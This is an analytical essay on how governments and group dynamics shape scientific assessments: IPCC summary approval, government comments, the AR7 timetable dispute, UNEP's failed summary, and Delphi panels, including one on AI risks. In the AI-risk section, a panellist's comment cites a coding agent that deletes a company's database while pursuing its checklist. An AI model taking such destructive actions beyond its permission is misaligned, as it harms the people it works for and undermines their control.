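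Hai also asked whether countries quarrel less when the science is more certain. Hai scored each pair of countries on each statement: 100 if they took the same side, −100 if they took opposite sides, and 0 if they didn't interact. Countries that vote differently at the UN tend to clash, but they clash less over uncertain statements. In the model with the most controls, each standard deviation of distance between two countries' voting records lowers their score by 0.235 on the most certain statements and by 0.145 on the least certain. Hai at one point describes the interaction between distance and uncertainty as negative, but the results table gives it as +0.03, and the positive sign fits the rest of the analysis.

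Hai's explanation is that uncertainty gives rival polluters something to agree on. China and the United States may disagree over who should cut emissions, but both can gain from a text that stresses doubt, because it weakens the case for anyone to make cuts. When the evidence is firm, they can't do this and go back to arguing about responsibility. If Hai is right, a lack of conflict during approval can be a bad sign, because governments may be agreeing to stress doubt.

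The effect is small, though. Even for two countries five standard deviations apart, moving from the most certain to the least certain statements raises the score by only 0.37, and that estimate is noisy. For the United States and Saudi Arabia, which agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, it would mean about two fewer disagreements. Another possible explanation is that delegates simply cared less about uncertain statements, which would produce much the same numbers because silence scores higher than disagreement.

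### The missing phase-out

Omissions from a summary can matter long after the approval session. Before approving the 2022 summary on mitigation, governments commented on a draft that mentioned the phase-out of fossil fuels. Hai found that China proposed referring instead to phasing down coal power without carbon capture and phasing out inefficient subsidies, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted to remove the phrase. "Phase-out" appears once in the approved summary, in reference to facilities with high emissions.

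In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which was presiding over that year's UN climate conference, said there was "no science" behind the demand to phase out fossil fuels to keep warming below 1.5 °C. A spokesperson said it was simply quoting the science. Hai argues that the UAE could say this partly because the IPCC's report barely mentioned a phase-out. Some governments had asked for that gap, and it then became an argument in the next negotiation.

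Hai concludes that the fossil-fuel producers lobbied successfully. In the summary, they largely got what they had asked for in their comments. The authors' reasons are less clear. The IPCC is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and "phase-out" was also a demand in the climate talks, so the authors could have had legitimate reasons to avoid it. Those reasons would not strengthen the UAE's inference, because a summary can leave out a policy option for reasons unrelated to the evidence for it.

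### Which comments succeed

Governments sent 4,954 written comments on the draft of that summary, about 115 per page. Each one shows which government made the request, what it asked for and on which line, so the comments are a richer source than reports of a meeting. Bayer and Crippa divided the draft into 40 parts and found that countries with more oil wealth per person comment more. Their simplest model predicts about 3 comments per part from a country with almost no oil, such as Spain, and about 13 from Saudi Arabia (plausible range 6 to 29).

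Countries also choose which topics to comment on. Those with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, and those with large farm sectors or high beef consumption on land use. Small island states also seemed more interested in carbon capture, though the size of that effect is uncertain. One draft sentence said that progress towards net zero in industry required carbon capture "for remaining CO2", meaning the emissions left after other measures. Norway, an oil producer, asked the authors to delete those words, which would have removed the limit. Saint Lucia wanted at least a footnote on the technology's potential drawbacks.

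Like most governments, Norway did not get its way. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) tracked 3,646 of the comments into the revised draft, excluding purely editorial comments, those from the European Union as a bloc, and those that made several points or covered several passages. The IPCC authors incorporated 31 percent of these comments, and 8 percent led to deletions. The 31 percent figure is generous because the coders counted any change that met a comment's point in language or in spirit.

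Crippa and Bayer print ten comments chosen at random, which show how varied the requests were:

- India asked the authors to delete the word "potential" from one passage, and they did.
- Argentina wanted "low carbon options" in place of "plant-based diets", without success.
- Saudi Arabia complained, also without success, that a projection of warming under current policies was "policy prescriptive".
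- The United States asked why solar power had 3 percent of the electricity market and onshore wind 6 percent when both had about 700 gigawatts of capacity. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity for the same capacity.

Crippa and Bayer tested whether having compatriots among the authors helps a government. Each passage in the summary cites the chapters it is based on, so they could identify the team responsible and calculate the share of its members employed in the commenting country. They then compared each country's success on passages where that share was high with its success where it was low, adjusting for how easy each passage was to change.

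In their model, the chance that the authors incorporate a country's comment rises from 43 percent when no academic on the team works in that country to 63 percent when about a third do. The chance of a deletion rises from 4 to 8 percent, but this estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But Belgium and Saint Lucia did well with few or no compatriots on the team.

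The effect was strongest for academics, and weak and uncertain for authors who worked for ministries, companies or other international organisations. If governments were simply giving orders, ministry employees would probably be the most obliging. Crippa and Bayer therefore suspect that academics favour their home governments to help their careers, since governments make prestigious appointments and decide which research areas get public money.

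They also surveyed 225 people who had worked as IPCC authors, 19 percent of those they invited. Two thirds said IPCC reports influence national research strategies and funding. Almost half had felt, or had heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting a report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research. Only 10 percent considered the summaries purely scientific. The answers make a career motive plausible, but they don't show how often anyone acted on it. Authors with strong feelings about governments may also have been more likely to reply.

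### When the government is right

The authors may have accepted some comments because they were correct. The American question about solar and wind power, for example, would surely have led to the same new caption if a student had asked it. Crippa and Bayer use the draft from before the government review as an approximation of the science, so they treat favouring some governments' comments as biasing the report away from the science. But drafts contain mistakes, and government reviewers catch some of them. An acceptance rate of 31 percent is consistent with the authors carefully picking the best third of the comments, but also with their giving in to the governments they most feared.

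The effect of shared nationality is harder to attribute to better comments, because the comparison accounts for anything that improves a country's comments across the board, such as a large staff or fluent English. But it does not account for a country's strength in one subject. British academics made up 12 percent of the team behind a passage on energy demand, which in the model adds about 9 percentage points to the chance that a British comment on it succeeds. If Britain has many experts on energy demand, its officials can also consult them before writing. Their comments on that passage may be better than their comments on forests, and would then succeed more often even if the authors ignored nationality. Crippa and Bayer checked that the length, readability and technicality of the comments made no difference to the result, but none of these measures whether a comment is right.

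An experiment can deal with this problem by keeping the comment the same and changing only the sender, and Crippa and Bayer included one in their survey. They showed authors six invented draft statements, each with an invented comment, and randomly varied which government had supposedly sent it. This is close to the test described earlier, except that every sender was a government and none was a student without a vote.

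The authors showed no favouritism towards their own governments. They were about 5 percentage points less likely to accept a comment from their own government, a difference that could easily be chance. With 167 authors in the analysis, the experiment was too small to rule favouritism in or out, and Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 to detect an effect of that size. They still believe their original finding. They argue that IPCC authors normally work in teams and can cite the underlying report to justify a decision, whereas in the experiment each person decided alone with no report to cite, so favouritism would have been harder to excuse. They acknowledge that they developed this explanation after seeing the results.

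The report missing from the experiment may matter simply because authors need it to tell a good comment from a bad one. One author told Crippa and Bayer that governments are "sometimes correct" that the underlying report contains the detail they want to add, and that "sometimes they just bring their politics".

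## What does government approval gain, and what does it cost?

Many people who have run the IPCC think approval is worth the trouble, because a government can't easily dispute a text it has agreed to. In 2009 the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that all the world's governments had approved the latest report "and therefore have full ownership of its contents". Christopher Field and Vicente Barros, who co-chaired the working group on impacts, wrote in 2015 that approval sessions create "broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge", which they considered key to the reports' influence. Kari De Pryck, who watched IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, quotes both statements in *Governmental Approval* and says governments are generally expected not to question approved statements in other international talks, especially the UN climate negotiations.

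### The case for approval

Suppose a government claims in treaty talks that AI models do not help anyone carry out cyberattacks. If the only report on the subject comes from independent scientists, the government can call them biased or complain that nobody from its region took part. If its own delegate approved a statement a year earlier that AI models do help, the government has to explain what has changed.

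Even a weak sentence is useful in a negotiation. The five experts' "at least 2 percent" is a poor guide to the danger, but anyone who signed it can no longer argue that the chance of catastrophe is zero. De Pryck notes that civil society groups have also used approved text, citing the summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits to take advantage of their political status.

Delegates and authors also learn from each other. The delegates, who may come from a weather agency or a foreign ministry, usually spend a week going through the findings with the people who wrote them. The authors find out which sentences policymakers can't follow. According to De Pryck, most government comments make the summary clearer, and some provide a "reality check" on statements that are too theoretical. Authors also prepare more carefully, making sure they can trace each statement to its evidence, because they will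 have to defend it to people with reasons to attack it.

Cash, Mitchell and colleagues (2003), in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, found that scientific information tends to influence policy when its audience sees it as relevant to the decisions at hand, credible as science, and legitimate, meaning that its producers treated differing interests and views fairly. Approval plausibly helps with relevance, since governments can ask for what they need, and with legitimacy, since each has had a say. But Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to strengthen one of these qualities often weaken another. Approval may make the summary less credible if governments appear to have edited the science.

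### How good is the evidence?

De Pryck calls approval "undeniably" one of the main reasons for the IPCC's high legitimacy among policymakers. That may well be true, but there is no IPCC without approval to compare it with. The panel is also unusually large and old, and it has a direct link to a treaty process, any of which could explain its standing. Pachauri, Field and Barros all held senior posts in the IPCC. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the UN-backed platform on biodiversity adopted similar procedures, but this suggests only that other people found the case for approval convincing.

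Selection can also make approval look more effective than it is. Suppose a government would dispute 20 of a draft's 100 findings in any later negotiation. If it gets those 20 removed, it will dispute none of the remaining 80. Observers will see it stand by everything it approved, even though approval changed neither its views nor its behaviour.

Governments don't always stand by what they approved. In 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5 °C, but the United States added a statement to the meeting record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a text "welcoming" the report, out of concern that others could use it to demand stronger action. The conference instead welcomed the report's timely completion.

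This weakens the ownership argument but doesn't refute it. The American delegation probably wouldn't have issued a disclaimer if approval committed it to nothing. Perhaps approval makes it embarrassing for a government to call a finding false, but leaves it free to ignore the finding. That would still be useful, but it is much less than "full ownership". Approval also covers only the findings that remain in the summary, so it didn't help counter the UAE's "no science" claim about phasing out fossil fuels.

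### Outlines and elections

Approval can draw authors into bargaining too. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 synthesis report, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which Broome says "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides settled the next day. The paragraph may well have deserved its place, but the delegates cooperated because they might otherwise lose the authors, and the same threat from a graduate student would have had no effect.

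Governments also influence a report long before anyone drafts a summary, because they decide whether to produce it and approve an outline of its chapter titles and the points for each chapter. Delegates can bargain over an outline more easily than a finding because the authors haven't yet assessed any evidence that might contradict a delegate, and leaving out a topic doesn't make an outline false.

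Delegates spend much of this stage testing how different audiences could interpret a term and checking whether it already appears in policy documents. De Pryck calls this "weighting", a term borrowed from the political scientists Hannah Hughes and Alice Vadrot. Some governments have opposed including "fossil fuel" and "Nationally Determined Contributions" (the Paris Agreement's name for countries' own climate plans) in outlines. Oil producers wanted to draw attention away from the main causes of climate change, and other objections came from unresolved conflicts in the climate talks. The outline still leaves authors a lot of freedom within each topic, so a government that wins at this stage makes a finding less likely to appear but doesn't rule it out.

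Governments also elect the IPCC's Bureau, the group of scientists who lead its work and select authors from lists of nominees. In 2002 they replaced the chair, the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson, with Pachauri. The United States had backed Pachauri, and a year earlier ExxonMobil had asked the White House in a memo whether Watson could be replaced. Many developing countries voted for Pachauri, an Indian, for a different reason: both previous chairs had come from rich countries. Because an election leaves no edited text to examine, its effect on the reports is even harder to judge than usual. But if governments do better when their own academics are on the writing team, as Crippa and Bayer found, they have good reason to care who picks the team.

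### Bargaining over dates

Governments also decide when the reports will appear. They did so with little difficulty for the fifth and sixth assessments, according to IISD's *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan*. They have argued about the schedule for the seventh since January 2024.

The dispute is about the global stocktake. Every five years under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress on climate change, and they should use the results to set their next targets. The second stocktake ends at a UN climate conference in late 2028. The working groups' co-chairs proposed finishing all three main reports that year. Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries support this. China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want a longer schedule, which would mean finishing at least one report after the stocktake ends.

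Each side can appeal to one of the qualities that Cash and colleagues identified. The Netherlands argued that reports delivered after the stocktake would be much less relevant to policy. India and Kenya appealed to legitimacy, arguing that scientists and officials from developing countries need time to take part and that three reviews in quick succession would overwhelm small delegations. India added that the IPCC's purpose is broader than serving one review under one treaty.

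About 330 delegates attended an IPCC meeting in Bangkok in March 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), which draws largely on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, reports that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, and its secretariat had left the timetable off the provisional agenda because they saw no sign that anyone would change position. On the first day, Saudi Arabia, India, China and others insisted on adding it. Some delegates did not have their governments' permission to discuss the subject, and others with little money did not attend.

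Saudi Arabia told the meeting that putting off the subject risked leaving the budget unapproved. In Elster's terms, the statement has the form of a warning, but it could also serve as a threat because the budget needed Saudi Arabia's agreement.

The delegates couldn't agree on how to prepare for their next discussion. Eleven governments, most of them European, rejected a draft decision that included a task group. When Skea proposed dropping the task group and postponing the matter, a larger number of developing and emerging economies objected. The meeting ended without a decision, and Skea said afterwards that he hadn't heard any new arguments. The delegates also failed to approve the minutes of the previous three sessions. European countries and Panama wanted the minutes to name the countries that had spoken, but Saudi Arabia opposed this. When minutes also need everyone's agreement, a government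 can bargain over whether they show its part in the negotiations.

The next session, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, was the sixth that failed to agree on the timetable, but it narrowed the choice to four schedules. Bomzan (2026) lists them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an NGO group sympathetic to the longer schedule. The table sorts the schedules by the date of the last report.

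| Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |

Every option delivers the report on physical science before the stocktake ends. Governments disagree about when to publish the other two reports, which cover the harm that climate change does and how to cut emissions. This fits Hai's finding that the main conflict in IPCC plenaries concerns responsibility. India and Saudi Arabia, however, would say that the physical science report has to come first and that the others need proper spacing.

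Skea suspended the session without a decision on the dates or on the budget for the rest of the cycle. He had said in April that publishing the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. When governments met again online in early December, they postponed the decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027. If Skea's estimate was right, the reports can no longer be published by the end of 2028, and the countries that wanted a longer schedule have got one without governments agreeing to it.

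The same online meeting did agree on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". The budget and the timetable had become linked because some countries objected to budget proposals that seemed to favour a particular timetable. In Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December meeting, the Chilean delegate Fabrice Lambert explains that without an agreed budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has, so author meetings and plenaries would have stopped. That would have hurt nearly everyone, whereas a deadlock over dates mainly hurts the countries that want the reports early.

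The IPCC announced in a press release that it could continue all its planned work. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, called the press release "misleading", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). He accepted that the work could continue, but said conditions would be very difficult.

Delegates can bargain over a schedule in a way they can't over a finding. If a delegate asks for a false sentence, the authors can point to the underlying report and refuse, but no underlying report gives a correct publication date. Skea told the delegates in Addis Ababa that the decision was theirs and that compromises were unavoidable. It would be alarming if he said the same about sea-level rise. Dates are also easy to split, since two sides that want September and July can settle on February. This bargaining isn't drift,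 because nobody presents a timetable as a finding about the climate. But a government can keep an unwelcome finding out of a decision by delaying it, without disputing it.

It is hard to establish whether anyone is doing this on purpose. The concern about participation has substance. More than 30 African countries warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would hinder them at the online meeting in December, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than 10 were able to take part. A rushed review could also let more mistakes through. But a longer schedule has scientific drawbacks. The chair's own options paper listed the loss of authors and outdated literature among the risks, which Russia dismissed as minimal. Adding the timetable to the Bangkok agenda at the last minute, when many small island states were absent, also seems inconsistent with a concern for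 inclusion. The least developed countries, which presumably find reviews hardest to staff, mostly support the faster schedule. This suggests that limited capacity doesn't fully explain the opposition to it, but it is no reason to doubt Kenya's sincerity.

### A report without an approved summary

Governments have kept talking in the IPCC's case, but at UNEP they gave up on a summary. The agency publishes the Global Environment Outlook, a very large scientific assessment, roughly every five years. Member states had asked for a summary for policymakers to accompany the seventh edition, and UNEP scheduled a meeting in Nairobi from 27 to 31 October 2025 to approve it (UNEP, 2025). The rules required consensus, which the delegates did not reach. UNEP said this had never happened before.

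AFP's *Fight over fossil fuels nixes key text of UN environment report* (2025) reports, from minutes of the meeting, that Saudi Arabia and the United States opposed references to phasing out fossil fuels. Other countries objected to passages on gender, conflict and environmentally harmful subsidies. Watson, the former IPCC chair and a co-chair of this assessment, told Webber (*UN says world must jointly tackle issues of climate change*, 2025) that the Americans had stayed away until the last day and then said they didn't agree with anything in the report. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, also recalled that they spoke only at the very end. A government that rejects everything doesn't identify any passage to reword, so the authors learn very little from its objection about what might be wrong with the text.

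UNEP published the full report in December anyway. Almost 300 scientists from 83 countries produced it, and it runs to more than 1,200 pages. UNEP issued an executive summary with it, but not one that governments had negotiated. Some coverage wrongly said that the report had no summary at all.

This can be read as a failure of approval. A few governments prevented the rest from adopting a text, and Watson told the BBC, in remarks that Kapital FM carried, that those few had "basically just hijacked the process". The consequences appeared within days at the UN Environment Assembly, where member states set UNEP's direction. Some delegations wanted a decision there to mention the new report. Others objected that governments had not approved its summary, and the reference was removed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025). Delegates also worried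 that fewer policymakers would use the findings.

The deleted reference is some of the best available evidence that approval matters, because governments used the lack of approval against the report. But they might have found another objection if the summary had been approved. The assembly's ministerial declaration welcomed the report's launch, which is about as much as the climate conference did in 2018 for a report whose summary every government had approved. Switzerland, on behalf of 58 countries, regretted the challenges to the science. The United States, which has also refused to back international reports on AI risk, dissociated itself from the declaration and every other decision of the assembly, and would probably have done so even if the summary had been approved.

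The other reading is that the failure to agree preserved the experts' text. According to Power Shift Africa's *EXPOSED*, which cites the BBC, the scientists refused to "water down or change their findings". Delegates might have reached agreement by removing the phase-out of fossil fuels and the other disputed passages, much as governments removed the income groups from the 2014 summary on mitigation. Policymakers would then have had a text that every government had approved but that lacked one of its main conclusions. Instead, Watson could tell reporters that the world clearly had to eliminate fossil fuels over the coming decades, and nobody could cite an approved summary as the more cautious official version.

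The second reading seems more convincing for a reader who wants to know what the evidence shows, because the scientists lost a diplomatic endorsement but kept their conclusions. The meeting was still a clear loss for a negotiator who needs a text that opponents can't disown, and the same thing could happen regularly. Andersen said she hoped it wouldn't set a precedent. Governments that dislike an assessment have now seen that they can block its summary and then cite the missing summary as a reason not to mention the report.

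The scientists could refuse because UNEP was able to publish the main report without the summary. Stavins had felt unable to refuse in Berlin because he feared for the whole document. In the timetable dispute, no report appears on time unless governments agree on a date, so those willing to wait have the advantage.

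## When does a Delphi panel converge on evidence, and when on the group?

Experts on a Delphi panel answer the same questions separately and anonymously, so nobody can veto the result, hold up a plenary or trade one paragraph for another. This rules out most of the ways in which governments shaped the texts described so far. But after each round the organiser shows the experts what the others think and asks them again, and those in the minority may change their answers only because they are in the minority. The resulting agreement can mislead readers who take it for evidence, as a bargained text can, though the experts aren't bargaining, because they get nothing in return for changing their answers.

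### How the method works

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Delphi in the early 1950s for military forecasting. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) says the method's purpose is to obtain the most reliable consensus of a group of experts through a series of detailed questionnaires, with controlled feedback between them.

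*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The experts first give their estimates. The organiser then calculates the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and invites anyone outside it to defend their estimate or reconsider it. For the five experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, the range is 5 to 20, so this invitation goes to the experts who said 2 and 40. Everyone then answers again after seeing the feedback. The group's result is a statistic, such as the median, so the experts don't have to agree on it.

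In the first round of a Delphi panel, everyone answers before seeing anyone else's view. This avoids the problem in the models of experts who speak in turn, where two early speakers could silence the other eighteen. From the second round on, the panelists have all seen the group's answer, so their answers are no longer independent.

Organisers usually turn to Delphi when they have little evidence. Khodyakov (2023) writes that expert consensus often substitutes for empirical evidence where none exists. The lack of evidence also makes the results hard to check. Before Delphi, RAND had looked for the best way to combine the predictions of horse-racing tipsters, who find out within a day whether they were right, whereas a panel that estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe may never learn how accurate its estimate was.

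### What a narrower range shows

In most of RAND's experiments, the experts' answers converged markedly. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that a wide spread in the first round typically shrank with each later round. This convergence does not by itself show that the experts were getting closer to the truth.

Suppose the five experts are instead estimating something that can be looked up later, such as the percentage of a country's hospitals that suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack last year. They again say 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40, and the true figure is 30. The table compares two possible second rounds. In one, the experts see only the group's median, and each moves halfway towards it. In the other, one expert circulates a good survey of hospitals that points to 30, and each moves halfway towards 30.

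| | Answers | Gap between highest and lowest | Median | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 | 38 | 10 | 18.6 |
| After seeing the median | 6, 7.5, 10, 15, 25 | 19 | 10 | 17.3 |
| After reading the survey | 16, 17.5, 20, 25, 35 | 19 | 20 | 9.3 |

The gap halves in both cases, so readers can't tell from that alone whether the experts learned anything about hospitals. The median is more informative because it doesn't change if the experts only move towards it. Here it changes only when they read the survey, though a misleading survey would have changed it too.

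Moving towards the group is sometimes right. If the true figure were 10, moving halfway to the median would cut the average error from 10.6 to 5.3. When most of an expert's colleagues give lower figures, that is relevant evidence, as long as the colleagues know the subject and reached their figures independently.

Counting this information twice would be a mistake. Once the experts have adjusted to one another, their agreement is worth less than five independent judgments but more than one judgment copied by four others, the two cases calculated earlier. Readers need the first-round answers to judge how much it is worth.

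The range can also narrow without anyone changing their mind. If the expert who said 40 gets tired of defending that figure and drops out, the gap between the highest and lowest answers falls from 38 points to 18.

### The burden on outliers

Under Helmer-Hirschberg's procedure, only experts whose estimates fall outside the middle range are asked to defend them. If 10 and 20 are inside that range and 40 is outside, the expert who said 40 can either explain the estimate or avoid explaining it by changing it to 20, while the expert who said 10 doesn't have to explain anything, even if 10 was a guess. But an outlier may well know something the others don't, and asking for reasons is a good way to find out. Whether the rule spreads evidence or pressures dissenters to conform depends largely on whether the other experts read the explanations.

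In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated "in principle and probably in practice". He objected that organisers presented raw opinion as systematic prediction, that experts' answers were often indistinguishable from laypeople's, and that the procedure could manufacture agreement through group suggestion. He wanted to replace Delphi with more rigorous questionnaires and experiments.

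Sackman seems right to object to treating convergence as a success. If the procedure usually narrows the range of answers, a narrow range is weak evidence that the experts have found the truth. This doesn't show that any particular panel was wrong, and a better questionnaire would not supply the answer to a question about a future catastrophe.

We can adapt the test for telling argument from bargaining by asking whether a panellist would have made the same change after reading the argument without knowing how many colleagues agreed with it. If not, the group changed the answer. An organiser could check this by showing some panellists only the reasons and others only the numbers.

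### A panel of 272 experts on AI risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used Delphi to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or by referral, 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. Of those who gave a region, 79 percent were from North America or Europe.

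The experts answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Between rounds they saw histograms of the group's answers and the other experts' anonymous comments, with summaries that a language model had helped to write. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

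For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or something comparable, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts, which Saeri and colleagues deliberately left unspecified.

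The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
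| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations it stayed above 10 percent for five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 percent), and inequality and unemployment (11 percent). It was at least 5 percent for all 24.

The interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent describes uncertainty about the average, not the range of expert opinion. Individual opinions varied far more. For dangerous capabilities, 120 experts claimed the relevant expertise. If all of them answered, an interval of that width implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average. A panel in which four fifths said 8 percent and one fifth said 75 percent would have about the same average and spread. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts disagreed sharply about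 the probability of catastrophe.

The panel did not converge on the figures that attracted the most attention. Saeri and colleagues don't claim that it did, and they applied no consensus threshold to those figures. They also don't report how much the answers or their spread changed between rounds, which a reader would need to know to judge the group's influence. An unchanged answer would also be ambiguous, because the survey filled in each expert's earlier answers to save time. The expert may have reconsidered the answer and kept it, or may never have looked at it again.

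### Agreeing on the question

The panellists disagreed partly about what counted as a catastrophe. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", evidently dividing $100 billion by five years. Someone who reads the scale this way could call a catastrophe nearly certain without expecting anything worse than today's fraud. Another panellist pointed out that the threshold would be met if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each were out of work for a year, even if society was flourishing overall.

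The baseline for measuring harm was also unclear. One panellist asked whether the scale measured all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. Vasco Grilo raised a similar question in a comment on Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, an announcement by one of the study's authors. Grilo wrote that if the probabilities would be much the same for all sources of risk, AI may have become associated with dangers that it didn't increase.

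Feedback between rounds can clear up such misunderstandings, which is one reason Saeri and colleagues give for using Delphi. If two experts answer 5 and 90 percent because they read the threshold differently, their answers should move closer once they notice. This convergence is useful, but neither expert has learned anything about the danger. Even with feedback, the experts in this study interpreted the questions on the welfare of AI systems so differently that Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of the main charts.

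### What panellists said about changing their minds

Several of the experts' comments from the study's second and third rounds describe a change of mind. One expert had rated schools and universities as minimally vulnerable to risks from AI systems interacting with each other, but raised this to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. The expert reasoned that students, teachers and administrators all use AI tools now, and that schools differ so much in their IT and resources that consistent oversight is difficult. Another expert raised the severity rating for competition between AI developers after being persuaded that it could lead to other disasters, for example by causing companies to cut corners on safety.

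Others kept their ratings despite the group's view. One, who thought every group was highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating." Another disagreed with the panel that users were highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that such attacks hit developers first even if users eventually suffer. One expert moved away from the group, raising several ratings for overreliance on AI because the others' low ratings seemed complacent.

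The language model's summaries spread minority arguments as well as majority ones. The summary on misaligned AI mentioned experts who thought that AI has no real goals. One panellist quoted this and replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal in every sense that matters. This is about as close to a debate as an anonymous survey can get. It also shows that the person or program writing the summaries has a lot of influence, since busy experts may read nothing else.

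These comments show that some panellists responded to arguments, but not that most did. Saeri and colleagues chose them partly because they were clear and concrete and offered distinct reasoning. An expert who glanced at the histogram and moved a rating one step towards the middle would have had little reasoning to write down, so was less likely to have a comment chosen.

### When the question is what to do

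In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed a different kind of Delphi for policy questions, which have no single correct answer. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the whole range of positions and the assumptions behind them, so it needs participants who disagree, and the organiser doesn't try to get them to agree.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran a Delphi panel on European AI policy in 2024. They invited 203 people and got answers from 29 over two rounds, mostly academics, policymakers and think-tank staff, with very few from industry. Participants rated separately how likely and how desirable each development was. One statement was that the European Union would set up citizen panels or something similar for AI governance. Participants tended to rate the policies they found most desirable, including more citizen participation, as less likely.

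People who want citizen panels have a reason to call them likely, since a prediction can make a policy look inevitable. Asking the two questions separately helps show whether they do this, and most people in this group apparently didn't. Ojanen and colleagues also chose not to show participants the full first-round results, partly because they weren't looking for a consensus. Pressure to match those results therefore probably contributed little to the participants' agreement that the future of EU rules on AI depends more on enforcement than on technical detail. The second round had only 19 answers, though, so the finding may not hold for experts in general.

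Combining a Policy Delphi with a forecast causes trouble because the middle answer means something different in each. If half a panel puts a probability at 10 percent and half at 30, then 20 may well be closer to the truth than most individual answers. If half a panel believes that developers should bear almost all the responsibility for a risk and half believes almost none, the midpoint is "moderately responsible", which nobody on the panel believes and which can't be close to the true value because there isn't one.

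The participants differ too, because a forecast needs people who know the subject and a policy exercise needs people who represent the various interests. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, note that researchers, especially in medicine, now use Delphi both to elicit expert judgements and to engage stakeholders. A panel that does both at once can easily report a conclusion as expert knowledge when it is only what the stakeholders would accept.

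### Severity and responsibility

In the 272-expert study, the experts answered both kinds of question. They estimated how severe each risk was and rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible seven groups were for addressing it. Developers of general-purpose AI typically got a median of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. AI users and the wider public got no more than 3.

Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and whether it contributes to the harm. Evidence can settle much of the last two but not the first, and a single rating doesn't show which of them an expert had in mind. Two panellists rated regulators very differently, though they may have agreed on every fact. One rated governments and regulators minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that nobody holds judges responsible for crimes. The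 other called regulators highly responsible for AI that works worse for some groups of people, reasoning that only regulators can make standards binding.

Panellists may also have a stake in who gets the blame. One, from an AI start-up that had struggled to get computing power from the big cloud companies, rated such companies highly responsible for inequality and unemployment. Another, drawing on experience at an organisation that deploys AI, argued that deployers are primarily responsible for protecting privacy. The second panellist's view is more persuasive because they seem to have had little to gain from it.

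Of the 227 experts whose type of employer is known, 9 worked for leading AI companies and 12 for governments. The panel held these two groups most responsible, but they employed only about 9 percent of these experts, too few to move a median much even if they had all answered in their own interest. Universities and other research organisations employed 69 percent. They have no AI product to defend, though some might benefit from stricter rules that create demand for their advice.

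In their statement on competing interests, Saeri and colleagues say that anonymity and reporting only aggregate results limit how much individual interests could influence the findings. These measures do limit the influence of any one panelist's interests, but they would not correct for an interest that most of the panel shared. Without separate results for each type of employer, readers can't tell whether there was one.

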